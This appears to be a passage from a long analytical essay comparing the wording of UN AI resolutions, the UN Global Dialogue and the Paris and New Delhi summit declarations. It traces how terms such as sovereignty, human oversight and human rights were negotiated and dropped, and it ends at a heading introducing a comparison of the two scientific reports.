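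On the day of the vote, China's ambassador, by then Fu Cong, said what the text had left out. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that he criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and called on Washington to lift its sanctions. A government that gives up a phrase in a text can still use it in public remarks, as Wu Zhaohui had used "equal rights" at Bletchley.

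The loss of "human control" is harder to explain, since keeping the phrase would not have hurt China and few governments would have opposed it. One likely reason is that a resolution about training and infrastructure has less need of safety language, and Fu called the American text "more general" and the two "complementary". Another likely reason is that diplomats at the UN associate the phrase with weapons, which both texts exclude. "Frontier" is absent because neither the initiative nor the American resolution had used it.

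The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) said that the resolution "fully embodies the core principles" of Xi's initiative, and did not dwell on the proposals that had been dropped. The description is fair for the proposals on helping developing countries, but not for those on sovereignty and human control. Some sympathetic readers also misread the resolution. Correa heads the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up in Geneva. His *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation* (2024) said that the resolution calls for robust frameworks against risks such as cyberattacks, but the resolution does not mention cyberattacks.

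### Who asked for what

Negotiators spent more than three months on resolution 78/265, holding over 40 hours of sessions and receiving comments from 120 countries. No public compilation text shows which government wanted which words, so the evidence comes from officials talking to reporters. One American official said the drafters had "generally" included most of the edits that Russia, China and Cuba suggested, but did not list those edits.

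Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that developing countries had obtained new language on the threat to jobs and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access. In the final text, the Assembly encourages research on labour markets and help for workers, "especially in developing countries", but the words "electricity" and "broadband" do not appear. The nearest equivalents are "digital infrastructure connectivity" and "major structural impediments", so either the diplomats summarised loosely or somebody replaced the two specific terms with abstract ones before the text was final.

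One phrase in the American resolution probably came from China. In paragraph 9, the Assembly recognises the need for cooperation to promote "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The article "a" is missing, as often happens when negotiators insert a phrase into someone else's sentence. For years, the Chinese foreign ministry had used nearly the same adjectives to complain about other governments' treatment of companies such as Huawei. Three months after the American resolution, the phrase appeared in China's own, with the article restored and a stronger verb. There the Assembly "calls upon" the international community to provide such an environment. Fu then told reporters that American policy did not foster such an environment. Razdan, in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, quoted the phrase with "free"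 in place of "fair".

The Assembly did, however, add references to human rights. The Chinese initiative never uses the term, referring only to the "rights and interests" of humanity and of various groups. Resolution 78/311 mentions human rights three times, not counting the titles of other documents, and one of these passages repeats a long formula from the American text about their "full respect, promotion and protection". The United States and the European sponsors are the most likely to have wanted this language. Nate Evans, a spokesman for the US mission, said the day after the vote that negotiators had shaped the Chinese resolution to "further the vision and approach the U.S. set out in March".

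These accounts and the comparison above support only a few attributions. The American government supplied "safe, secure and trustworthy", and the Chinese government supplied the emphasis on capacity-building. China had also proposed "equal opportunities", though only as one of three terms. Developing countries obtained the passage on jobs. Nobody has said publicly who removed "equal rights", "unilateral coercive measures" or "sovereignty". The earliest public version of the Chinese resolution appears to be the one tabled on 25 June, after four rounds of consultations, and all three had been removed by then.

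### The Compact and resolution 79/325

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in New York on 22 September 2024, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In its AI section, governments agreed to set up an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue on governance. They also promised more capacity-building and "robust human oversight" of AI systems in compliance with international law.

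At the last minute, Russia and a few supporters proposed amending the Pact to say that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. China's initiative uses "sovereignty" to mean this kind of non-interference. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment. Many of the governments in the majority value their sovereignty highly, but they did not want to reopen a text that had taken months to negotiate.

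The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, set out how the two bodies would work. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. Three of their drafts are public and show how the text changed. They are the second revision, from June, *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the third, of 24 June, and the fourth, of 17 July.

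| | Second revision (June) | Third revision (24 June) | Fourth revision (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme on capacity | "capacity gaps" and no more | adds access to applications, high-performance computing and skills | same | same |
| Open source | not a theme | a theme | a theme | a theme |
| Agreed outcome on AI governance | a chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact | a resolution | a declaration | "common understandings" |
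| What is limited to non-military AI | the Compact | the resolution | the resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue | the resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue |

The theme on development became more detailed, but the planned outcome became weaker. In June the negotiators were still considering a resolution, but in August they settled for "consultations to agree on common understandings" as an input to the later review. The drafts also tightened the rules for the Panel's 40 members. The second revision "encourages" candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, and from the third revision onwards the Assembly "requires" it.

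Again, no draft names the government behind a change, but the statements after the vote give some indication. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, listed "robust capacity-building" among the group's core priorities and said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility". Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. Developing countries probably sought the longer theme on capacity, and the Europeans may have wanted the disclosure rule, though others may have wanted both.

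Iraq's delegate also invoked "sovereignty, equity and transparency", but only "transparency" is in the resolution. As with Fu a year earlier, governments' speeches included words they had not got into the text.

The American position had changed by then. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* contrasts Washington's record up to 2024, when it led a UN resolution and backed several other AI agreements, with its refusal to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025. On the morning 79/325 was adopted, the American delegate demanded a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, but she let the AI resolution pass by consensus. A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert control over AI.

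Of the five concepts, only development rights feature much in 79/325, where they appear as capacity-building. The resolution does not use "frontier", "fairness", "sovereignty" or "equal". Control appears as "robust human oversight", one of seven themes for discussion, in wording close to the Compact's. At Seoul, ministers had worried about AI systems that might "evade human oversight". The UN resolution treats oversight as something governments and companies should provide, along with transparency and accountability, and does not mention the possibility that a system might resist it. The American resolution of 2024 had illustrated the term with examples such as a person reviewing an automated decision.

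### The first Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside a summit of the UN's telecommunications agency. The organisers grouped the Assembly's seven themes into fewer clusters. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they put capacity gaps and open source together under "Bridging AI divides" and used the American phrase "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" as the heading of another cluster. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the governments' main session as "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches". That title contains no word for danger, whereas the first summit in the Bletchley series had "safety" in its name.

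The Dialogue included far more governments than any of the safety summits. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while other reports give more than 4,200 people and nearly 170 states.

The two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, for which they alone were responsible. The governments did not negotiate a declaration. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw four areas of emerging convergence. The first two, which would both have fitted into resolution 78/311, were that AI holds promise for development, provided that countries build capacity as well as gain access, and that divides in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.

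Child protection also featured prominently, as Joris de Mooij noted in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), written for New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Almost every government could agree on this subject, which none of the five concepts had covered. De Mooij argued that the wide membership that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will test this, as its co-chairs have to look for the "common understandings" that the Assembly asked for.

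Some people involved in the UN's work on AI want it to borrow from the summits. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposed a common baseline for safety made up of the OECD principles, the G7's code of conduct, UNESCO's recommendation and the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul. They also wanted developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. If the UN adopted the proposal, the vocabulary that companies and their evaluators had worked out would become agreed language for governments that were never at Seoul. The list contains no Chinese text, which may be a problem in a forum where China has many allies.

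### What happened to human rights

The most pointed criticism of Geneva came from *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), in which the lawyers Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns examined the governments' statements for references to human rights. They found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77 and China or the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia lead. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". The lawyers thought universal access to AI was the only theme that could produce real commitments.

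The division is not simply between rich and poor countries, or between democracies and others, since Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, and Uruguay did. A speech of a few minutes is weak evidence of a government's policy, and every member of the Group of 77 had accepted resolution 79/325, which lists human rights among the Dialogue's themes.

The resolutions themselves support the critics better. In March 2024 the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. This is the firmest sentence in any of the three resolutions, because it asks governments to stop doing something. In July 2024 the Assembly said only that human rights "must be respected". In August 2025 it treated respect for human rights as a subject on which governments might share best practices. The March 2024 sentence remains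 in force as a recommendation, but the later resolutions did not repeat it.

Nobody could enforce the American resolution. When China co-sponsored it, Roll Call (2024) wrote that the resolution's effect on China's reported use of AI against Uyghur minorities was unclear. A government's endorsement gives campaigners something to quote, but a clear prohibition would be more useful to them than an agenda item.

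The documents also differ on who holds the rights. The American text gives them to individuals, who can hold them against their own government, while China's initiative gave "equal rights" to countries, which hold them against other countries. The G77's members can also see development as a rights question, since the 1986 declaration made it a human right. By 2026 the "equal rights" of countries had survived only as "equal opportunities", and the speakers at Geneva were divided over the rights of individuals.

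### Why military AI is left out

All three resolutions exclude military AI, and the exclusion grew wider each time. In 78/265 the Assembly limits its discussion to systems "in the non-military domain". In 78/311 it adds that the resolution "does not touch" military development or use. In 79/325 it applies the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do.

The United States chose the first of these exclusions. An official told reporters that leaving military uses out was "a purposeful choice in pursuing a consensus-based UN resolution", and that they were being discussed elsewhere. Washington was then collecting signatures for its own declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 54 countries supported by 2024 but China had not signed, according to Breaking Defense. Fu said that China was taking part in the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons and would support a separate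 Assembly resolution on military AI. The two largest military powers in AI therefore each had a forum they preferred, and neither had to concede to the other.

The UN's internal organisation suggests the same thing. In 2024 the General Assembly sent the question of lethal autonomous weapons to its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Both non-military AI resolutions of that year came under an agenda item on economic and social development, though China had circulated its initiative under security items as well. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, but it belongs to the disarmament agenda and is not part of the Dialogue.

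Leaving out the military narrowed the vocabulary. The initiative's call for prudence with military AI has no counterpart in the Chinese resolution. "Human control" is the central term in the Geneva weapons talks, where campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control" over decisions to attack. The civilian texts instead use "human oversight", which suggests an official reviewing a loan decision more than a soldier able to call off a strike.

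Excluding military use from resolution 79/325 also made its development language easier to agree on. The United States defends its chip controls by pointing to possible military use, and the Assembly can endorse building "capacity in high-performance computing" in developing countries without addressing that argument. A government still faces the argument when it applies for an export licence.

China's initiative had called for joint action against terrorists' misuse of AI, but resolution 78/311 does not mention terrorists. Its exclusion of military AI cannot be the reason, since terrorists are not a military. The omission probably has more to do with the resolution's subject. The American text hardly goes further, with only a passing reference to "malicious actors".

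The limit affects the Panel most, because its members are supposed to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and the same model can serve a ministry of education and an army. The 40 scientists may study whether people will be able to stop an AI system that manages a power grid, but the Assembly has told them not to study whether people will be able to stop one that controls a military drone.

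## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: inclusion, sustainability and sovereignty

The summits also avoided military AI. A footnote to the joint statement from France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 limited it to "civil applications and use of AI only". The declaration from India's AI Impact Summit a year later does not mention the military. Within that limit each host could choose its subject, and France and India both chose different subjects from Britain's.

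The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the adopted Paris text with a list of 60 signatories, and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has the Indian text with 89 endorsers. Both texts are under a thousand words. By the counting rule used for the earlier documents, they compare as follows:

| Wording | Paris statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
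| "frontier" (of AI) | 0 | 0 |
| "control" (over AI systems) | 0 | 0 |
| "fairness" | 0 | 0 |
| "equal rights" | 0 | 0 |
| "sovereignty" | 0 | 1 |
| "safety" | 4 | 0 |
| "security" | 0 | 2 |
| "risk" | 1 | 0 |
| "governance" | 5 | 0 |
| "human rights" | 3 | 0 |
| "inclusive" | 4 | 0 |
| "sustainable" | 6 | 0 |
| "access" | 0 | 7 |
| "voluntary" | 1 | 10 |

### What Paris called a risk

The Paris signatories used the word "risk" only for the danger AI poses to "information integrity", which is diplomatic language for disinformation. They also listed digital divides, inequality, market concentration, energy use and effects on jobs as concerns, but did not call them risks. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) had predicted that the summit would explore bias as well, but the statement contains neither "bias" nor "discrimination".

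In the passage on safety, the signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but they set out no next steps, even for the risk thresholds planned at Seoul.

The Paris statement's silence on catastrophic risks was the host's choice. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for President Emmanuel Macron, had recently dismissed such risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". According to RUSI, delegates heard much the same in the opening address. Discussion of the first International AI Safety Report took place in a back room, and companies' safety frameworks came up only at events that participants hastily organised in hotels. Stuart Russell called the omission "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the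 Paris AI Summit*.

Critics of Bletchley had argued that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. If they were right, present harms should have gained attention when the French dropped the focus on future catastrophes, but they gained very little. RUSI found discussion of current harms "notably muted" too. On energy and jobs, the signatories promised mainly to monitor the effects of AI, through an observatory with the International Energy Agency and a network of observatories for the labour market. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a think tank, called the energy observatory an important step but also wanted stronger international efforts against harms to particular groups.

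France had other aims for the Paris summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people, while France brought together more than 1,000 from over 100 countries and announced more than €109 billion in planned investment. In his speech, Macron presented AI as a force for progress. Even when he described a European model for AI, he emphasised intellectual property, creativity and protecting children, and left out the fundamental rights and trustworthiness that the EU had stressed since 2020.

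### The terms France brought in

In the statement, "sustainable" covers the UN's development goals, economic growth and the electricity that data centres use. The signatories noted that the Paris summit was the first to discuss AI and energy. The subject suited France, which has a large nuclear industry, as Macron pointed out when he answered Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug".

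The statement also lists "avoiding market concentration" among its priorities, and no earlier summit text had named that problem. France had a commercial reason to raise it, because it is home to Mistral, the strongest European competitor to the American developers. The statement does not elaborate on the phrase. The full priority is to make innovation thrive by "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". An "and" is probably missing, and the sentence could be read literally to mean that concentration drives the recovery.

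The oddest borrowing is the principle that countries must have "ownership of their transition strategies". It comes from the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, which Macron launched at a 2023 summit on climate and development finance. There, "transition" meant the move to a low-carbon economy, and "ownership" meant that lenders should not dictate a poor country's path. Nobody explained what countries were transitioning to in the case of AI. The phrase was still useful because it acknowledged each government's right to set its own course without using the word "sovereignty", and many developing countries had already accepted it.

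The Paris statement includes the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which attracted pledges of money in Paris and is supposed to support shared data, models, audits and training. A footnote in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) names nine founding countries: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. This version, from the French presidency, also lists non-government signatories, including a European consumer organisation, two French research institutions and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. None of the companies that made the Seoul commitments is on the list.

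### Britain's refusal

Britain said it agreed with much of the statement but objected that the text gave too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address "harder questions" about national security. When a Conservative peer asked about this in the House of Lords in July, Twycross (2025), a junior minister, gave nearly the same explanation in a letter. She pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so sustainability was evidently not the obstacle.

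The Paris statement supports Britain's complaint about security. It never uses the word "security" or mentions misuse by terrorists or criminals, which had worried British officials since 2023. The complaint about governance is odder. The statement uses the word "governance" five times and reaffirms the UN's plans for a dialogue and a scientific panel. This is vague, but Britain had accepted equally vague language before. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

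Downing Street denied that Britain was following Washington, as many observers had assumed, saying "This isn't about the US". A spokesman added that the statement did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that if the Americans declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider doing the same.

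Britain's conduct a year later makes the official explanation for its refusal to sign in Paris harder to accept. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention governance and refers only in passing to "potential security aspects". By the standard it applied in Paris, Britain should have refused again. In both years it did what the United States did, but that is only two cases, and Britain may simply have tired of being left off the list of signatories.

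### The American refusal

JD Vance, the US vice-president, set out the American view in a speech to the Paris summit. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) quotes his warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also attacked the European Union's data protection rules and its Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

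The speech explains American policy better than it explains the refusal to sign, since the statement does not contain the word "regulation" and the signatories did not promise any. The objections to the text were about its vocabulary. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A *Times* article reproduced by Storyfa adds that they had pushed to remove language on inclusive and sustainable AI and on international frameworks. The French kept all of it, word for word, from the draft of 30 January to the final version.

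Some of the offending words in the Paris statement had little to do with the American dispute over diversity and inclusion programmes, which Trump had ordered federal agencies to end in his first days back in office. The statement uses "diversity" twice, once for the variety of companies and projects in AI and once for languages. "Inclusive" mostly concerns who can take part and which countries get access. But the title contained the words "Inclusive and Sustainable", and an American official would have had to defend it at home three weeks into the new administration, when explaining what the text meant would not have helped.

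China signed the Paris statement after signing neither of the government texts at Seoul. The Paris statement included no commitments for China on frontier models, and its passage on helping developing countries build capacity was close to China's own diplomatic positions.

### New Delhi's seven chakras

The Indian government organised its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, and the declaration has a section on each. Each section praises a use of AI or a condition for it, then mentions at least one initiative:

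| Section of the declaration | What goes with it |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
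| Access for Social Empowerment | An unnamed platform for exchanging practices |
| Human Capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook |

The New Delhi text describes all of these as voluntary except the two playbooks, which are clearly not rules. It also mentions the summit's "three Sutras" without listing them. These are People, Planet and Progress, so the text still refers indirectly to the planet, which appears in the Paris title.

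The Indian hosts added Sanskrit phrases to the declaration. It opens with a principle that it translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and its section on AI resources uses *Vasudhaiva Kutumbakam*, "the world is one family". India had used that phrase for its G20 presidency in 2023. Indian newspapers reported that year that China objected to the phrase in G20 documents because Sanskrit is not an official UN language, but China endorsed the 2026 declaration.

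The New Delhi declaration's main promise is "access". The governments recognised the importance of affordable AI resources for "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". China's 2023 initiative had claimed that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. The New Delhi declaration uses similar wording but does not call this a right. Countries can buy access, which made the term easy for a seller of AI to accept. The declaration is the first in the series from a developing country, but it does not use the phrase "developing countries", which the Paris signatories had used. Fortune noted that it also does not mention the concentration of computing power, about 90 per cent of which the United States and China control.

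Only the section on security still touches on the summits' original subject. The governments called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust", and noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), which carried an AFP report, described the tone as cautious on risks ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the governments named no dangers. They listed "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks "that enable innovation" as remedies.

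Two of the seven pillars had different names while India was planning the summit. "Secure and Trusted AI" was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and "Access for Social Empowerment" was called "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". No published draft shows who asked for the changes. India may have made them unprompted, since Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after the Paris summit and the word "safe" was falling out of favour. But Washington had been objecting to the words "safety" and "inclusion" for a year.

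Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, still used the older vocabulary in his own remarks. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) quotes him calling for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and for "human safety and dignity" at the heart of AI. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people at the summit had discussed loss of control and other dangers in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

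### What changed between draft and adoption

The earliest published draft of the New Delhi text, the Council of the European Union's copy of 10 February 2026, does not differ in substance from the final version. The Paris draft that the Council circulated on 7 February 2025 differs from the adopted statement in one sentence and some notes.

| Text | Draft | Adopted version |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" in other forums |
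| Paris | No footnote on the platform's founders | Footnote naming nine countries |
| Paris | No footnote on dialogues | Footnote citing the UN's World Summit on the Information Society |
| New Delhi | Participants from "(number) countries" | Participants from "countries" |
| New Delhi | "In complimentarily with" | "In complementarity with" |
| New Delhi | "we will work to fostering" | "we will work to foster" |

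A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations spent seven months mapping AI governance, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The Council of the EU's copy of the Paris statement, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, includes a sentence crediting this work. The leaked draft of 30 January already has the weaker sentence that leaders later adopted. The drafters may have tried the stronger version and withdrawn it, or the Council may have been working from a different copy. Either way, leaders did not endorse a shared map of AI governance, and the two co-chairs published their conclusions under their own names.

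The Indian text probably took shape in about a month. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) records that the Commission's request to begin talks reached the Council on 15 January, and the 10 February draft is already marked "revised". The negotiations that changed "safe" to "secure" therefore took place before the published record begins.

The drafts also support Vaishnaw's explanation for the delay, since the extra day added signatures without changing the wording. eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) reported that, on the Friday when the declaration was due, he told reporters that there was "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximise the number". The number has since grown, and the copy on the Indian Ministry of External Affairs website has 92 endorsers, three more than the embassy's, including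 Colombia and Costa Rica. The list includes Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, but not Nigeria or South Africa, which signed in Paris.

### Why Washington signed

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a day after Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The IT ministry of India, the host country, cited a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good.

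Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She said the American signature showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and would do little to protect the public. A month before the summit, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) had described each meeting in the series as a tussle between the host's ambitions and the AI industry's, in which the original idea of safety had become diluted.

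The reference to industry-led measures supports Kak. But her explanation fits New Delhi better than the difference between the two summits. The Paris statement also placed no obligations on companies, and apart from two words on market concentration, it contained little for the industry to fear. If a weak text were enough for Washington, it could have signed in 2025.

The table of counts suggests a simpler answer, which is that the words Washington disliked had gone. The Paris statement uses "governance" five times and the New Delhi declaration never uses it, and the same is true of "inclusive", "sustainable" and "human rights". The Paris signatories listed the UN's resolutions and its Digital Compact, while the governments in New Delhi referred to "existing international and other initiatives". *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) calls "climate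 or equity" "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", and neither word is in the declaration. India wrote about energy efficiency instead, which an American official can favour without mentioning the climate.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) emphasizes the words that India added, "voluntary" and "non-binding", and interprets the signature as a sign that the administration may accept soft cooperation while opposing binding rules. The two explanations are compatible. The United States also had other interests in India. On the day of Kratsios's speech, the two countries signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains directed against China. Refusing to sign the host's main text the same weekend would have strained this cooperation.

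Signing the declaration committed governments to little, as the EU's response shows. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the endorsement as reaffirming the EU's commitment to "strengthening global AI governance", which Kratsios had rejected. The EU and the United States could both point to the same text because it does not mention global AI governance.

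Kratsios welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" in the summits' names, but doubted that the changes were "much more than cosmetic", because forums such as the UN's dialogue on AI still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

### Frontier companies, different promises

The word "frontier" survived in New Delhi in the title of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Vaishnaw announced on 19 February. Telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the companies, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. All five American companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which used "frontier" for models whose dangers needed thresholds. In New Delhi the word was closer to a compliment, and it extended to Indian developers whose models did not match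 the most capable in the world.

One of the companies' two promises was to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and skills. As at Seoul, some companies had already started doing what they promised. Anthropic had published reports of this kind since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT use that September.

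The other promise was to test models in under-represented languages and cultural settings. At Seoul, "evaluation" had meant looking for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, but in New Delhi it meant finding out whether a model works as well in Marathi as in English. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the promise the first of its kind and credit years of work by language researchers and campaigners.

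This commitment is the closest the summits have come to a form of fairness that can be checked. A model that answers medical questions well in one language and badly in another treats people unequally, and a tester can measure the gap. Testing in several languages also matters for safety, because a developer that tests its safeguards mainly in English may not know how well they work in other languages. However, the Indian ministry's description allows companies "flexibility" in choosing tools and testing methods, and there is no equivalent of the promise made in Seoul not to release a model that fails. Russell, who had harshly criticized the Paris summit, told Fortune that it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped that binding international agreements would follow.

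### Four uses of "sovereignty"

The declaration uses "sovereignty" once, where governments promise to work towards a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty". The word here has its older sense of freedom from outside interference, as in China's 2023 initiative, and it protects a government's right to disregard any understanding the others reach.

In the summit halls, people mostly used "sovereignty" to mean a country's control over the AI it depends on, but they disagreed about what a country has to control.

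| Who | What a country should control | What threatens it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | Its own policy | Interference by other governments | A clause in the text |
| French and EU speakers | The power to keep AI running | A foreign supplier that withdraws service | European models and data centres |
| India | Services in its own languages, on its own public systems | Exclusion, high prices, models that do not fit | Local firms combined with foreign technology |
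| American officials | Its data, and the equipment it has bought | Global regulators, insecure rival suppliers | American chips, cloud services and models |

Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, put the European meaning of sovereignty most sharply when he argued in his speech that every government, hospital and public institution that runs on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mistral sells an alternative to American models, so he had an interest in the argument, but events had made it more persuasive. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune that Trump's attempts to acquire Greenland had changed far more in Europe than his American colleagues realised. During the summit, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for "technological sovereignty", opened a competition to build "sovereign, large-scale European AI models".

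As host, the French government had the chance to put this meaning into the Paris statement but did not. The closest phrases in the text are "ownership of their transition strategies" and "avoiding market concentration".

India's version is less strict about where the technology comes from. According to Brookings, the Indian strategy uses the country's public digital systems to deliver services in 22 languages, without trying to build every layer of AI at home. In an earlier report with the Centre for European Policy Studies, Brookings recommended this approach to most countries and called it "managed interdependence". Under this approach, a government identifies its dependencies, fixes those it can and spreads the rest over several suppliers. The investments announced in New Delhi involved both Indian and foreign companies. Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, pledged $110 billion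 over seven years for data centres and other AI infrastructure. The Tata group's new data centre business took OpenAI as its first customer, and the engineering firm Larsen & Toubro announced a venture with Nvidia.

Kratsios told governments that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning the best technology available and using it for their own people. He said that self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country and that waiting for it would leave a country behind. He argued that governments should buy the best parts available now, in practice from American companies, and let their own firms build on them. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the accompanying measures, under which the Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI firms in American export packages, several agencies and a new World Bank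 fund would offer finance, and the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers to help with public services.

Kratsios was right about self-sufficiency, and Brookings agrees with him. The American offer also included things buyers wanted: data kept within their borders and models they can adapt. He used the older meaning of sovereignty too, telling governments that joining international efforts could be a "sacrifice of national self-determination". Chinese diplomats had used this argument against American pressure, and Kratsios used it to encourage governments to buy American technology.

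Ownership does not give a buyer Mensch's button, though. A ministry that runs a downloaded model in its own data centre can carry on if relations with Washington break down, but one that uses a model through an American company's cloud cannot. Both need new chips after a few years, and the American government can require a licence for those. Yoshua Bengio said in New Delhi that relying on a partner is fine as long as the partner seems trustworthy, and that otherwise a country should be preparing "Plan B".

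Kratsios reminded his Indian hosts that Trump had repealed the Biden administration's export rule, which had put countries like theirs in "a supposed second tier", though India had no vote on the rule or its repeal.

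## The scientific reports: who defines loss of control

No summit declaration since Bletchley has used the word "control" about AI systems, but scientists who write for the same governments use it often. Two groups of them now publish assessments. The International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley governments asked for, came out in January 2025 and again in February 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which works under General Assembly resolution 79/325, published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on loss of control in September. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

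### Who writes, who pays and who decides

The table compares the second edition of the safety report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

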